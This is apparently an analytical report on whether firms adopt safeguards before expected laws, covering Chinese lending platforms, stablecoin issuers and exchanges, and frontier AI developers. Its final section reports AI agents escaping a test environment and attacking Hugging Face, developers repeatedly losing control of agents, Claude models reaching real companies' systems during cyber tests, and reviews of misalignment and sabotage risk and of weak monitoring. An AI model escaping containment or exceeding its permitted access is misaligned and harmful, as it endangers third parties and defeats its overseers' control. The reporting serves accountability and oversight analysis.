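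Custody also protected investors less than it seemed. The bank checked that money went where the platform directed, but not whether the borrower was real or likely to repay. Some platforms with bank custody still failed in the summer of 2018, when hundreds collapsed and investors rushed to withdraw.

Other platforms responded to the rules by changing what they sold. The 2016 rules capped what one person could borrow through a platform at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which hurt platforms that made large loans to businesses or against property. Small cash loans to consumers fitted easily under the cap and often carried very high charges. PPDAI, another platform listed in New York, offered cash loans while also meeting many of the new requirements. Regulators then restricted cash loans in December 2017, weeks after PPDAI had sold its shares to the public, so it had to adapt again.

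### How closure destroyed the return on compliance

Until 2018, a platform could reasonably expect that complying would let it stay in the industry. It would pay for custody and disclosure, register with its local government, and gain customers as weaker competitors closed. The 2019 instructions still allowed some strictly compliant platforms to continue, but within two years those were gone too.

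The example of the company with a $10 million safety system shows how much the prospect of closure matters. Installing early costs $8 million, and waiting costs $12.6 million if a rule arrives that the company has to meet. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the government will act. If it would regulate the industry and not close it, waiting costs $10.1 million on average, so the company should install early. If closure is as likely as regulation, there is only a 40 percent chance that the company will need the system. Waiting then costs about $5 million on average, so the company should wait, even though the chance of government action is still 80 percent.

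Investing in safety did little to protect a platform from closure, because one careful platform could hardly change the government's view of an industry with thousands of members. Officials were responding mainly to the frauds and the angry investors, so each collapse reduced the value of the safeguards that better platforms had already bought. Platforms that expected closure also had a reason to take what money they could while they were still open.

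Some spending kept its value even after a platform changed its business. PPDAI stopped raising money from individual investors in 2019, renamed itself FinVolution and went on arranging loans funded by banks and other institutions. Its methods for judging borrowers remained as useful as before, but it had less use for custody accounts for small investors. The government also allowed platforms to become small-loan companies, but a national licence required capital of at least 1 billion yuan (about $140 million), which few could raise.

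British lenders had much less reason to fear closure than Chinese platforms, which had to buy their safeguards first and then wait for a registration system that never came. The British government had said from the start that it wanted the loans to remain available, and a lender that met the rules on the first day could keep operating under temporary permission while the regulator considered its application.

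## Did crypto companies build safeguards before they were regulated?

Some crypto companies adopted safeguards before a law required them, but pressure from customers, investors and prosecutors was usually a more urgent reason than the expected law. Others moved to countries with looser rules or stopped serving places with strict ones. A crypto company can serve most of the world from almost anywhere, whereas British instalment lenders had to follow British rules to keep their British customers.

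An exchange lets people buy and sell digital coins, and it usually holds their coins and cash. A stablecoin issuer sells tokens for a dollar each and promises to buy them back at the same price. Customers of both need the company to have their money when they ask for it. An exchange should keep customers' funds apart from its own, an issuer should hold at least a dollar of safe assets for every token, and outside auditors should check both. Exchanges also need to check customers' identities to keep out money launderers. Customers benefit from separate funds, full reserves and audits, but many dislike identity checks, so an exchange that introduces identity checks before regulators require them may lose business.

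### What did Circle and Tether disclose about their reserves?

Circle and Tether issue the two largest stablecoins, USDC and USDT. They expected the same laws and prepared very differently.

| | Circle (USDC) | Tether (USDT) |
|---|---|---|
| Regular accountants' reports on reserves | Monthly from 2018 | Quarterly from 2021 |
| First breakdown of reserves | July 2021 | May 2021 |
| Reserves since then | Cash and short-term US government debt from late 2021 | Dropped companies' short-term debt in 2022; kept some bitcoin, gold and loans |
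| Full audit of the company | Published in its stock market filings | August 2026, unpublished |
| EU stablecoin licence | 1 July 2024 | Did not apply |
| Preparation for the US law | Applied to open a trust bank, June 2025 | Launched a separate US coin, January 2026 |

Circle's monthly reports began before anyone had proposed a stablecoin law in Europe or the United States, so they can't have been a response to one. The 2021 change in its reserves is a better candidate for early preparation. In July of that year, the US Treasury secretary called regulators together to discuss stablecoin rules. The same week, Circle published its first breakdown of its reserves, which showed about 61 percent in cash and equivalents and some of the rest in corporate debt. A month later it promised to hold only cash and short-term government debt. But Circle had also just announced plans to list on the stock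 market, and journalists were asking what backed every large stablecoin. Interest rates were also so low that Circle gave up little income by holding safer assets.

Tether first made regular disclosures under a 2021 court settlement with New York's attorney general, who had accused it of hiding about $850 million in losses. The settlement required Tether to publish quarterly reports on its reserves for two years. That same year, a federal regulator fined Tether $41 million for falsely claiming that ordinary currency fully backed its coins (Garcia, 2026, *Tether announces it has brought on a Big Four firm*). Tether kept publishing the reports after the two years ended, which suggests that customers had come to expect them.

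### How did the two companies respond to the EU's law?

The European Commission proposed its crypto law, MiCA, in September 2020, and the law's stablecoin rules took effect on 30 June 2024. An issuer needs authorisation and must keep at least 30 percent of its reserves in banks, or 60 percent if regulators classify its coin as significant. Circle got its licence in France the day after the rules took effect, so it must have done most of the work to qualify before then.

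A company that expects a law to make its product worse has a legitimate reason not to prepare for it. Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, objected that large bank deposits would make a stablecoin less safe. Tether had a commercial reason to say so, since it earns interest on government debt, but Circle's experience supports the objection. Circle had $3.3 billion of its reserves in Silicon Valley Bank when the bank failed in March 2023, and its stablecoin, USDC, briefly traded below 90 cents.

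Exchanges had to stop offering USDT to Europeans, and most waited until close to the deadline. According to *Does Regulation Bite at Gateways?* (Borri and Shakhnov, 2026), OKX removed it in March 2024, before the stablecoin rules applied. Coinbase followed in December 2024, Bitstamp in January 2025, Gemini in February, and Kraken and Binance on 31 March, the EU markets regulator's deadline for exchanges.

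Circle gained little from its rival's exclusion, at least at first. Across 14 exchanges, USDC's share of trading in the two coins rose from 17.7 percent in the fifteen days before 1 April 2025 to 18.2 percent in the fifteen days after. Borri and Shakhnov also compared the four exchanges that had the most European visitors to the other ten. USDC's share rose by about 6 percentage points more on the four, from a starting level of roughly 46 percent. Trading in USDT on those four fell by a fifth relative to the other ten, while trading in USDC did not clearly grow.

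It is hard to attribute even that change to the delistings, because three of the four exchanges had already removed USDT before the 30-day comparison began. Leaving out Kraken, the only exchange that removed it during those 30 days, makes the estimated effect larger. Using each exchange's own delisting date reduces the effect by almost half, and it is no longer statistically significant.

Tether's share of all stablecoins by value fell from roughly 70 percent in mid-2024 to about 60 percent in March 2026 (Garcia's figure). The European law may have contributed, but the American law and new competitors arrived in the same period, and the amount of USDT in circulation kept growing. Circle had a rival that would not comply, which is one of the conditions for an established firm to gain from a strict rule. But the European law covered only one region, and Tether could do without that market.

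### What are issuers doing before the US law binds?

President Trump signed the American stablecoin law, the GENIUS Act, on 18 July 2025. Issuers must hold a dollar of cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for every dollar of coins, and the largest must publish annual audited accounts. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed detailed rules in February 2026. Much was still undecided, since the OCC asked the public 211 questions in the proposal, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

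Regulators were supposed to finish the GENIUS Act stablecoin rules by July 2026 but missed the deadline, as The Block's *OCC races to finalize GENIUS Act stablecoin rules by November* (2026) reports. The OCC published its final rule on 21 October. That rule leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026).

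The delay gives companies two more months before the law applies, but less time to prepare with the final rules. The law takes effect 18 months after Trump signed it or 120 days after the final rules, whichever is earlier (OCC, 2026). If regulators had finished on time, it would have applied from mid-November, giving companies 120 days with the final text. Instead it applies from 18 January 2027, and companies have only 89 days with the OCC's final text.

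They also can't yet get a licence. On 19 November the OCC was still waiting for federal clearance of its application forms, according to PYMNTS's *Stablecoin Issuers Face January Approval Deadline Under GENIUS Act* (2026). Once the OCC can accept applications, it may take 30 days to decide whether one is complete and another 120 to rule on it. An issuer that applied on the day the law took effect might wait until mid-June.

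The OCC's answer to this problem favours issuers that prepared early. It generally expects to let existing issuers carry on without a licence while it considers their applications. But it sees no general reason to excuse them from the other requirements, because they have had 18 months to prepare, according to *OCC Outlines Waiver Process for Stablecoin Issuers Ahead of GENIUS Act Deadline* (2026). An issuer that already holds the right reserves can therefore stay in business, while one that was waiting for a licence before changing its reserves may have to stop issuing coins in the United States.

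Less than three weeks before Trump signed the law, Circle applied to open a national trust bank to look after its reserves. The OCC conditionally approved the application in December 2025. This looks like early preparation, although Circle had talked about becoming a national bank since 2021.

Tether created USAT, a separate coin designed to follow the American rules, and left its main coin, USDT, offshore. This lets it sell a legal product in the United States without changing USDT's reserves. Tether has little reason to hurry to make USDT comply, because American exchanges can keep selling unlicensed coins until July 2028.

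Tether also commissioned its first full audit. *Tether completes first full independent audit from KPMG* (2026) reports that KPMG gave the company's 2025 statements a clean opinion in August, but that Tether did not publish the audit. The Defiant's *Tether Clears First Full Audit From KPMG Without Publishing the Statements* adds that KPMG did not use the auditing standard that the American law sets for licensed issuers. Tether had been trying to raise up to $20 billion, and some investors had refused because it had no audit. The choice of standard and the fundraising both suggest that Tether wanted the audit mainly for investors.

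Tether had long said that big accounting firms feared for their reputations and that crypto had no standard rules. If that was true, the expected law may also have made auditors more willing to work for Tether, whether or not it affected Tether's own desire for an audit.

Tether's reserves have also grown relative to what it owes. Tether reported an excess of $6.3 billion at the end of 2025, and *Tether Made $1.5 Billion in Q3 and Doubled Its Reserve Cushion* (Daodu, 2026) gives $7.95 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The excess is a useful safeguard, but a very profitable company can build one without expecting regulation.

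### Who applied for New York's licence?

New York's financial regulator published draft licensing rules for crypto companies in July 2014 and the final version in June 2015. Companies had until August 2015 to apply for a licence or stop serving New Yorkers. Twenty-two applied by the deadline, and about ten others, including the exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex, said they would leave the state.

The licence required an anti-money-laundering programme, identity checks, safe custody, an information security team and a disaster recovery plan. *Crypto Wash Trading* (2021) puts the cost of getting it at $20,000 to $100,000, even for an exchange that already complied. That is small for a large exchange, but a start-up earning $10 a year from each customer would need 10,000 customers in New York to recover $100,000 in a year. Applying early did not guarantee a quick decision. Circle received the first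 licence in September 2015, but Coinbase waited until January 2017.

*Crypto Wash Trading* also compares three licensed exchanges with unlicensed ones. It looks for wash trades, in which someone trades with themselves to make an exchange look busier. Real trading leaves statistical patterns: for example, about 30 percent of trade sizes should begin with the digit 1, and people often choose round numbers. Trades on the licensed exchanges fitted such patterns, but many on the unlicensed exchanges did not. The study estimates that wash trades made up, on average, more than 70 percent of the unlicensed exchanges' reported volume.

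Honest exchanges may have been more willing to apply for a New York licence, so the licence may not be what made them honest. The licensed exchanges had only 0.8 percent of reported trading volume, which suggests that the others didn't apply because they could reach nearly the whole market without a licence.

### Why did FTX campaign for a federal law?

In 2022 the most prominent supporter of American crypto regulation was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the exchange FTX. He testified to Congress and lobbied for the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, a Senate bill introduced that August. The bill would have made exchanges register with the federal regulator for commodity markets and keep customers' money separate from their own. At the time, FTX was letting Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, spend FTX customers' money. When customers tried to withdraw their deposits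 in November, about $8 billion was missing.

The bill would have suited FTX better than some of its competitors. In 2021 FTX had bought a derivatives exchange that the same regulator already licensed. A decentralised exchange is software that matches trades automatically while customers keep their own coins. It may have no company behind it that could register or keep records, so requiring it to register could amount to banning it. Developers feared that a draft circulating in October 2022 was broad enough to cover decentralised exchanges. That month Bankman-Fried suggested licensing the websites through which Americans use these exchanges, but softened the proposal after an outcry.

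FTX may have wanted the law for reasons other than harming these rivals. Decentralised exchanges handled far less trading than ordinary ones, while a federal licence would have helped FTX expand in the United States, and campaigning for one made it look trustworthy. Days after the collapse, a Vox reporter asked Bankman-Fried whether his talk of good regulation had been just PR, and he agreed that it had.

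FTX would have needed about $8 billion to meet the bill's most basic requirement, so by August 2022 it could hardly have prepared even if it had wanted to. The bill might not have covered most of its business anyway, because its main exchange was in the Bahamas and officially refused American customers. Public support for a law is poor evidence of safety investment, because supporting a law costs a company much less than obeying it.

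Congress did not pass the bill. A successor covering the wider digital asset market lost a procedural vote in the Senate in September 2026 and was still pending in late October, according to EconoTimes' *GENIUS Act Sets Jan. 18, 2027, Start for Payment Stablecoin Issuer Regime* (2026).

### What does "proof of reserves" prove?

Within weeks of FTX's collapse, Binance, OKX, Bybit and other exchanges began publishing "proof of reserves" to show that they still had their customers' coins. Kraken had published similar reports before the collapse.

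Suppose an exchange owes four customers 5, 3, 1 and 1 bitcoin. It turns each balance into a short code, combines the codes in pairs until only one remains, and publishes that code with the total, 10 bitcoin. Each customer can then confirm that the total includes their balance, without seeing anyone else's. The exchange also shows that it controls at least 10 bitcoin.

An exchange can still cheat by leaving customers out. If one customer in a hundred checks, an exchange that omits 1,000 customers is almost certain to be caught. But if it omits only ten, there is about a 90 percent chance (0.99^10) that none of them checks. A dishonest exchange would therefore omit a few large accounts, preferably ones whose owners had not logged in for years and so were unlikely to check.

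The basic method could also have missed FTX's problem. Suppose an exchange owes its customers $10 billion and its owner's trading firm has an account with a balance of minus $8 billion. Adding up every account gives $2 billion, so the exchange seems to need only $2 billion in coins. Newer versions use cryptography to show that no balance is below zero, but they still don't show whether the exchange borrowed the coins for the day or owes money to lenders.

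Accountants did not want to vouch for the reports. Mazars, which had examined Binance's bitcoin reserves, stopped all such work for crypto companies in December 2022, weeks after starting it. The exchanges continued without Mazars, and Binance and OKX were still publishing monthly reports in 2025.

Pressure from customers explains the proof-of-reserves reports better than an expected law does. Exchanges began publishing them when customers were withdrawing billions of dollars, and the pending laws called for separate accounts and audits, not proof of reserves. The reports also outlasted the threat from American regulators, who dropped their lawsuits against Coinbase and Binance in 2025. Proof of reserves was cheap and persuasive, so exchanges had reason to use it whether or not a law was coming.

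### Was it cheaper to move abroad?

In the example of the $10 million safety system, installing early costs $8 million. Suppose the company can instead leave next year if the rule passes, at a cost of $M million, including the customers it would lose. Waiting then costs at most 0.9 × M × p million dollars. If M is below about 8.9, the company should not install early, even if the rule is certain to pass.

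Crypto companies can often relocate easily. *Global Trends in Cryptocurrency Regulation* (2024) cites research finding that moving between jurisdictions costs comparatively little, and names Switzerland and Singapore as popular places to sell new tokens. According to *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026), American token sellers had little to lose by moving their sales to Europe after the US securities regulator warned in July 2017 that its rules could apply to them, because they could reach buyers anywhere online. Tether moved its headquarters to El Salvador in 2025.

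Binance started in China in 2017, moved several times, and for years would not name a headquarters. Until July 2021, customers who had not proved their identity could withdraw 2 bitcoin a day, then worth about $80,000. Crypto Valley Journal's *Binance implements strict regulatory requirements* (2021) reports that Binance cut the limit to 0.06 bitcoin. In August, Binance made identity checks compulsory. Regulators in several countries had issued warnings about the company that year. American law had required such checks from exchanges serving Americans since at least 2013, so for that part of its business Binance was complying late with an existing rule.

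The checks may not have driven away many customers. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said it lost only 3 percent of its users, according to ForkLog. Zhao had reason to play down the loss, and the users who left may have traded more than average. Binance might have lost more if it had acted sooner, when customers had more alternatives. PYMNTS's *Why AML/KYC Regulations Left Cryptocurrency Exchanges With A Difficult Choice* cites a study that found weak or no identity checks at 56 percent of exchanges.

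Exchanges that had checks also did not always make them work. Many rules require extra checks only above a certain transaction size. Nershi used transaction data that included exchanges in the British Virgin Islands before and after the rules changed there, and found that customers adjusted the size of their transactions to stay below such thresholds. Exchanges failed to deal with this adequately, though their own monitoring should have detected it.

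In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to breaking American laws on money laundering and sanctions and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion. Zhao also pleaded guilty, resigned and later served four months in prison. Moving abroad had not protected the company, because it kept serving Americans. The commodities regulator put the fees Binance improperly earned from them at $1.35 billion. Assuming Binance gained nothing else, breaking the law was worthwhile only if it thought the chance of a $4.3 billion penalty was below about 31 percent.

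But Binance probably gained more than fees from its American customers. Traders prefer an exchange where many others already trade, so the American customers helped Binance attract others. In Borri and Shakhnov's data, which begin after the guilty plea, Binance handled an average of $20 billion of trades a day, more than seven times as much as Coinbase. President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025.

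## Have frontier AI developers invested in safety ahead of the laws they expected?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The leading ones tested their models for dangerous abilities and published safety policies before any American legislature came close to requiring either. The laws that followed mostly required what these companies already did, so the companies had little to prepare for. We know much less about what they spend on safety, and events in 2026 showed that some safeguards were weaker than the published policies suggested.

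Developers call these policies safety frameworks. In a framework, a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds them. The table shows how governments first asked for frameworks and later required them.

| Step | Main requirements | From when | Who already did this |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (voluntary) | Test models before release, including with outsiders; protect them from theft; report their abilities and limits | July 2023 | OpenAI and Anthropic had used outside testers |
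| Seoul commitments (voluntary) | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | May 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| EU code of practice (one way to comply with the binding AI Act) | Keep a framework; send regulators a report on each model; report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Most large American developers had frameworks, but reporting to a regulator was new |
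| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents | 1 January 2026 | The same developers, though unevenly; incident reports to the state were new |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports and registration | 1 January 2027 | California already requires most of it |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and let safety staff raise concerns anonymously (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026),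 or about $1 million every eight minutes.

New York's law closely follows California's. The main differences, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), are that New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and pay a share of the supervising office's costs, and lets the state's financial regulator write further rules. The earlier version that the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader and more punitive, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. A developer that prepared for that version would have done some unnecessary work.

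### Which practices came before any serious bill?

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months testing and adjusting it before release. The team that later became METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether the model could copy itself or acquire money and computers. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI published its own in December. The first prominent American bill that would have required something similar, California's SB 1047, appeared in February 2024. The governor vetoed it that September, and SB 53 replaced it the next year.

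In 2023, the developers had reason to expect some kind of law. EU institutions had been working on the AI Act for two years, and in May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the government should license powerful models. But nobody knew what an American law would require, and a company facing that uncertainty should start with flexible work, such as testing models and writing policies. A company might also do this work to forestall a law, or because its founders were worried about the technology, so we can't tell from the timing of the first frameworks which motive mattered.

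Most other developers acted later, when they had a deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Meta published its framework that month, and xAI published a draft. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced one, more than half of them in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). American federal policy was turning against regulation by then, so the Seoul promise explains the rush better than fear of a federal law does, much as the medical journals' deadline explained the rush to register drug trials. The EU's duties may also have contributed, since they were only months away.

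### Did lawmakers copy the developers?

In SB 53's opening findings, California's legislature wrote that the major developers "have already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, and criticized only the inconsistent or insufficient reporting of some developers. The law also lets a developer meet its reporting duty with a system card, which leading developers were already publishing with each new model. Because the law seems to have drawn on existing practice, a match between it and the companies' documents is almost no evidence that the companies anticipated it.

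The duties that were new in SB 53 are a better place to look for early preparation. One concerns models that a developer uses internally, where a model may have more freedom and weaker safeguards than in public. In October 2025, a month after the governor signed the law, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It covers the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage the company's work or otherwise act against its wishes, and METR reviewed it. The report describes the work as practice for obligations that Anthropic might face under its own framework, though it also looks like preparation for the law. The models it covers date from the summer of 2025, so the work may well have started before the governor signed.

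Anthropic clearly prepared one document for SB 53. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, it published a "frontier compliance framework" separate from its main safety framework. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which California Legislature records list as a sponsor of SB 53, calls the compliance framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends it as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

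Under SB 53, California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but the company decides most of what the framework promises. This gives the company a reason to promise as little as the law allows, so expecting the law may have weakened some commitments.

Whether a developer has complied with SB 53 can depend on the wording of its safety framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group said that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with strong hacking abilities, without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim*, 2026).

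### Did the most exposed developers do the most?

SB 53 exposes the large American developers to roughly the same duties, but they have behaved very differently.

| Developer | First safety framework | EU code of practice | Joined METR's early 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Signed | Yes |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Signed | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Signed | Yes |
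| Meta | February 2025 | Refused | Yes |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Signed only the safety chapter | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu | None by late 2025 | Did not sign | No |

The last column refers to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a voluntary assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally.

Independent graders see similar differences. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict AI regulation, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers got grades in the D range. Expected American laws can't explain why Anthropic did more than xAI, since both faced the same ones.

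The Chinese developers fit the exposure test better, because they have less to fear from American state laws and have published less about catastrophic risks. But they also had less computing power, and their models were usually some months behind. They do invest in the safety work that their own government requires. Since August 2023, a Chinese company has had to pass a government assessment, largely about banned content, before launching a public chatbot, so developers put a lot of effort into filtering political speech. This suggests that binding rules affect what developers work on, whether or not they also act before rules are passed.

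### What did developers weaken after 2025?

Federal regulation became less likely in January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to report safety tests to the government. In December 2025, Trump also told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). If developers had been investing in safety mainly because they expected federal rules, we should see them cut back.

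Some developers weakened their safety commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation weeks later. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous abilities its framework tracks and said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a safety report, which it published the following month. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable.

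But developers also strengthened some of their most expensive safeguards. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The same day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new filters that block help with biological weapons, because it could no longer rule out that the model would be useful for making them. OpenAI added similar safeguards to its ChatGPT agent in July, soon after the Senate removed the ten-year ban from the bill.

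Developers weakened promises about what they would do in future but strengthened safeguards against dangers that their own tests had started to show, so they didn't simply relax once the law looked less likely. Expectations of regulation had also only partly reversed, because SB 53 was becoming more likely in California while federal rules were becoming less likely.

Competition is a more natural explanation for the weaker promises. A developer that stops alone loses customers while its rivals carry on, and the public gains little. The ten firms in the earlier example faced the same free-rider problem. Anthropic now accepts outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors, which puts it at much less of a disadvantage than giving up a lead would. But according to Mowshowitz's reading of its stock market filing, it will slow down only if the whole industry does.

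### How much do developers spend on safety?

No major developer publishes an audited figure for its spending on safety, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires one. The available figures are scattered and mostly come from the companies themselves.

OpenAI made the clearest promise in July 2023, when it said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024. People familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team had never received close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

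Testing time seems to have fallen too. OpenAI had about six months to test GPT-4, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers now sometimes had only days. Efficiency may explain part of the drop, because developers had automated many tests and were releasing smaller, more frequent updates. But California was considering SB 53 at the time and the EU's duties were about to begin, so the drop is still evidence against the idea that developers were building up their testing as the laws approached.

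A lack of money does not obviously limit how much frontier developers invest in safety. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. We don't know what fraction of that computing will go to safety research. The fraction would also be hard to calculate, because the same work, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably, can make a model both safer and more useful.

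Forgone sales may be the best evidence that a developer was willing to pay for safety. Amodei, who is not a neutral judge, says the steps Anthropic took in the past year were very costly commercially, including delaying its Mythos model and aggressively filtering biology questions. Mowshowitz agrees that the steps were expensive but thinks that in several cases other considerations compelled Anthropic to act. No American law required the company to delay a model or block those questions, so if Amodei is right about the cost, the spending went beyond what the expected laws required.

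### What do the outside scores measure?

Most scores measure what a company has published. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on 30 indicators taken word for word from the 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. The average there was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. But companies got credit only for what their public documents showed, and they may have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret.

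*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores range from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best practice from each of the twelve would reach 52 percent. The scores measure only written policies, so a company could raise its score by writing a better framework and changing nothing else, or could score poorly because it describes excellent safeguards badly.

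### Do the safeguards work?

METR's reviews of Anthropic come closer to measuring the safeguards themselves. Since early 2026 Anthropic has published long reports on the risks from its models, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary.

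*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gave METR's assessment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

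The review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The main finding still affects how we interpret everything else, because a developer whose models can't yet do catastrophic harm will have low risk whether or not it has invested heavily in safety. Low risk so far is therefore weak evidence of adequate investment, and the risk will rise as the models improve unless the safeguards improve too.

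METR had similar doubts about Anthropic's claims on the risk that automated research could speed up AI development faster than anyone can manage. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the main evidence about the models' abilities in Anthropic's February report was a survey of 16 staff, because the models had already reached the top of most relevant tests. METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report showed it.

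Anthropic gave METR much more access that autumn. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

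In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had told the public that it ran such tests in secure environments and monitored them closely. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

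Anthropic also had failures. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained access to real companies' systems after a configuration error connected the models to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and found three of the incidents. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, until August, when it was collecting records for METR. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The August risk report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of the filters against chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic had not noticed at the time.

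These incidents are a poor basis for ranking the companies, because a developer that searches hundreds of millions of records will find problems that a less careful one would miss, and we know about the gap in the filter because Anthropic published it. But the incidents show that a developer can have a detailed framework, publish a long risk report and still fail to notice that a safeguard isn't working.

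### What else could explain the early work?

Founders' beliefs explain the earliest steps better than expected laws do. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly because they disagreed with how it was handling safety. Their beliefs would explain why Anthropic published a framework first, concentrated on catastrophes rather than everyday harms, and did more than competitors facing the same laws. In October 2026, the company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies selling shares have a legal reason to disclose every serious risk, though, so this is weaker evidence of belief than it sounds.

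Amodei's account combines beliefs with expected regulation. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which the company raises the standard for everyone by showing that responsible development is possible. That strategy could succeed through a law that copies the company's practices. If Anthropic adopted its framework partly to bring about such a law, as the frontrunner does in Urpelainen's model, then acting on beliefs becomes harder to distinguish from acting on an expected law.

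Developers also compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom worry about the technology they are building. A developer that cuts safety work could lose some of its best staff. According to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Within days Amodei called for more outside observers at AI companies, and METR got its greater access the next month. Staff pressure may have contributed, but Congress was also discussing a federal law, and the incidents of that summer were reason enough to act.

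In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026), who left to join METR, doubts that such pressures are enough. Benton argues that competition "pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety" because falling behind would hurt them too much. If that is right, recruitment can explain why developers have safety teams, but it does not make those teams large enough.

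Demand from business customers explains only some safeguards. A bank wants a model that won't leak its data or obey instructions hidden in an email, and it will pay for one. But it has no use for a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses, and a biotechnology company may find that filter a nuisance. Developers must have had another reason to build those filters.

Lawsuits have had a clearer effect on how developers address harms to individual users. In August 2025 the parents of a California teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over the teenager's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of hiding risks from users and endangering children (Fortune, 2026). But these cases came too late to explain the 2023 frameworks, which also dealt with different dangers.

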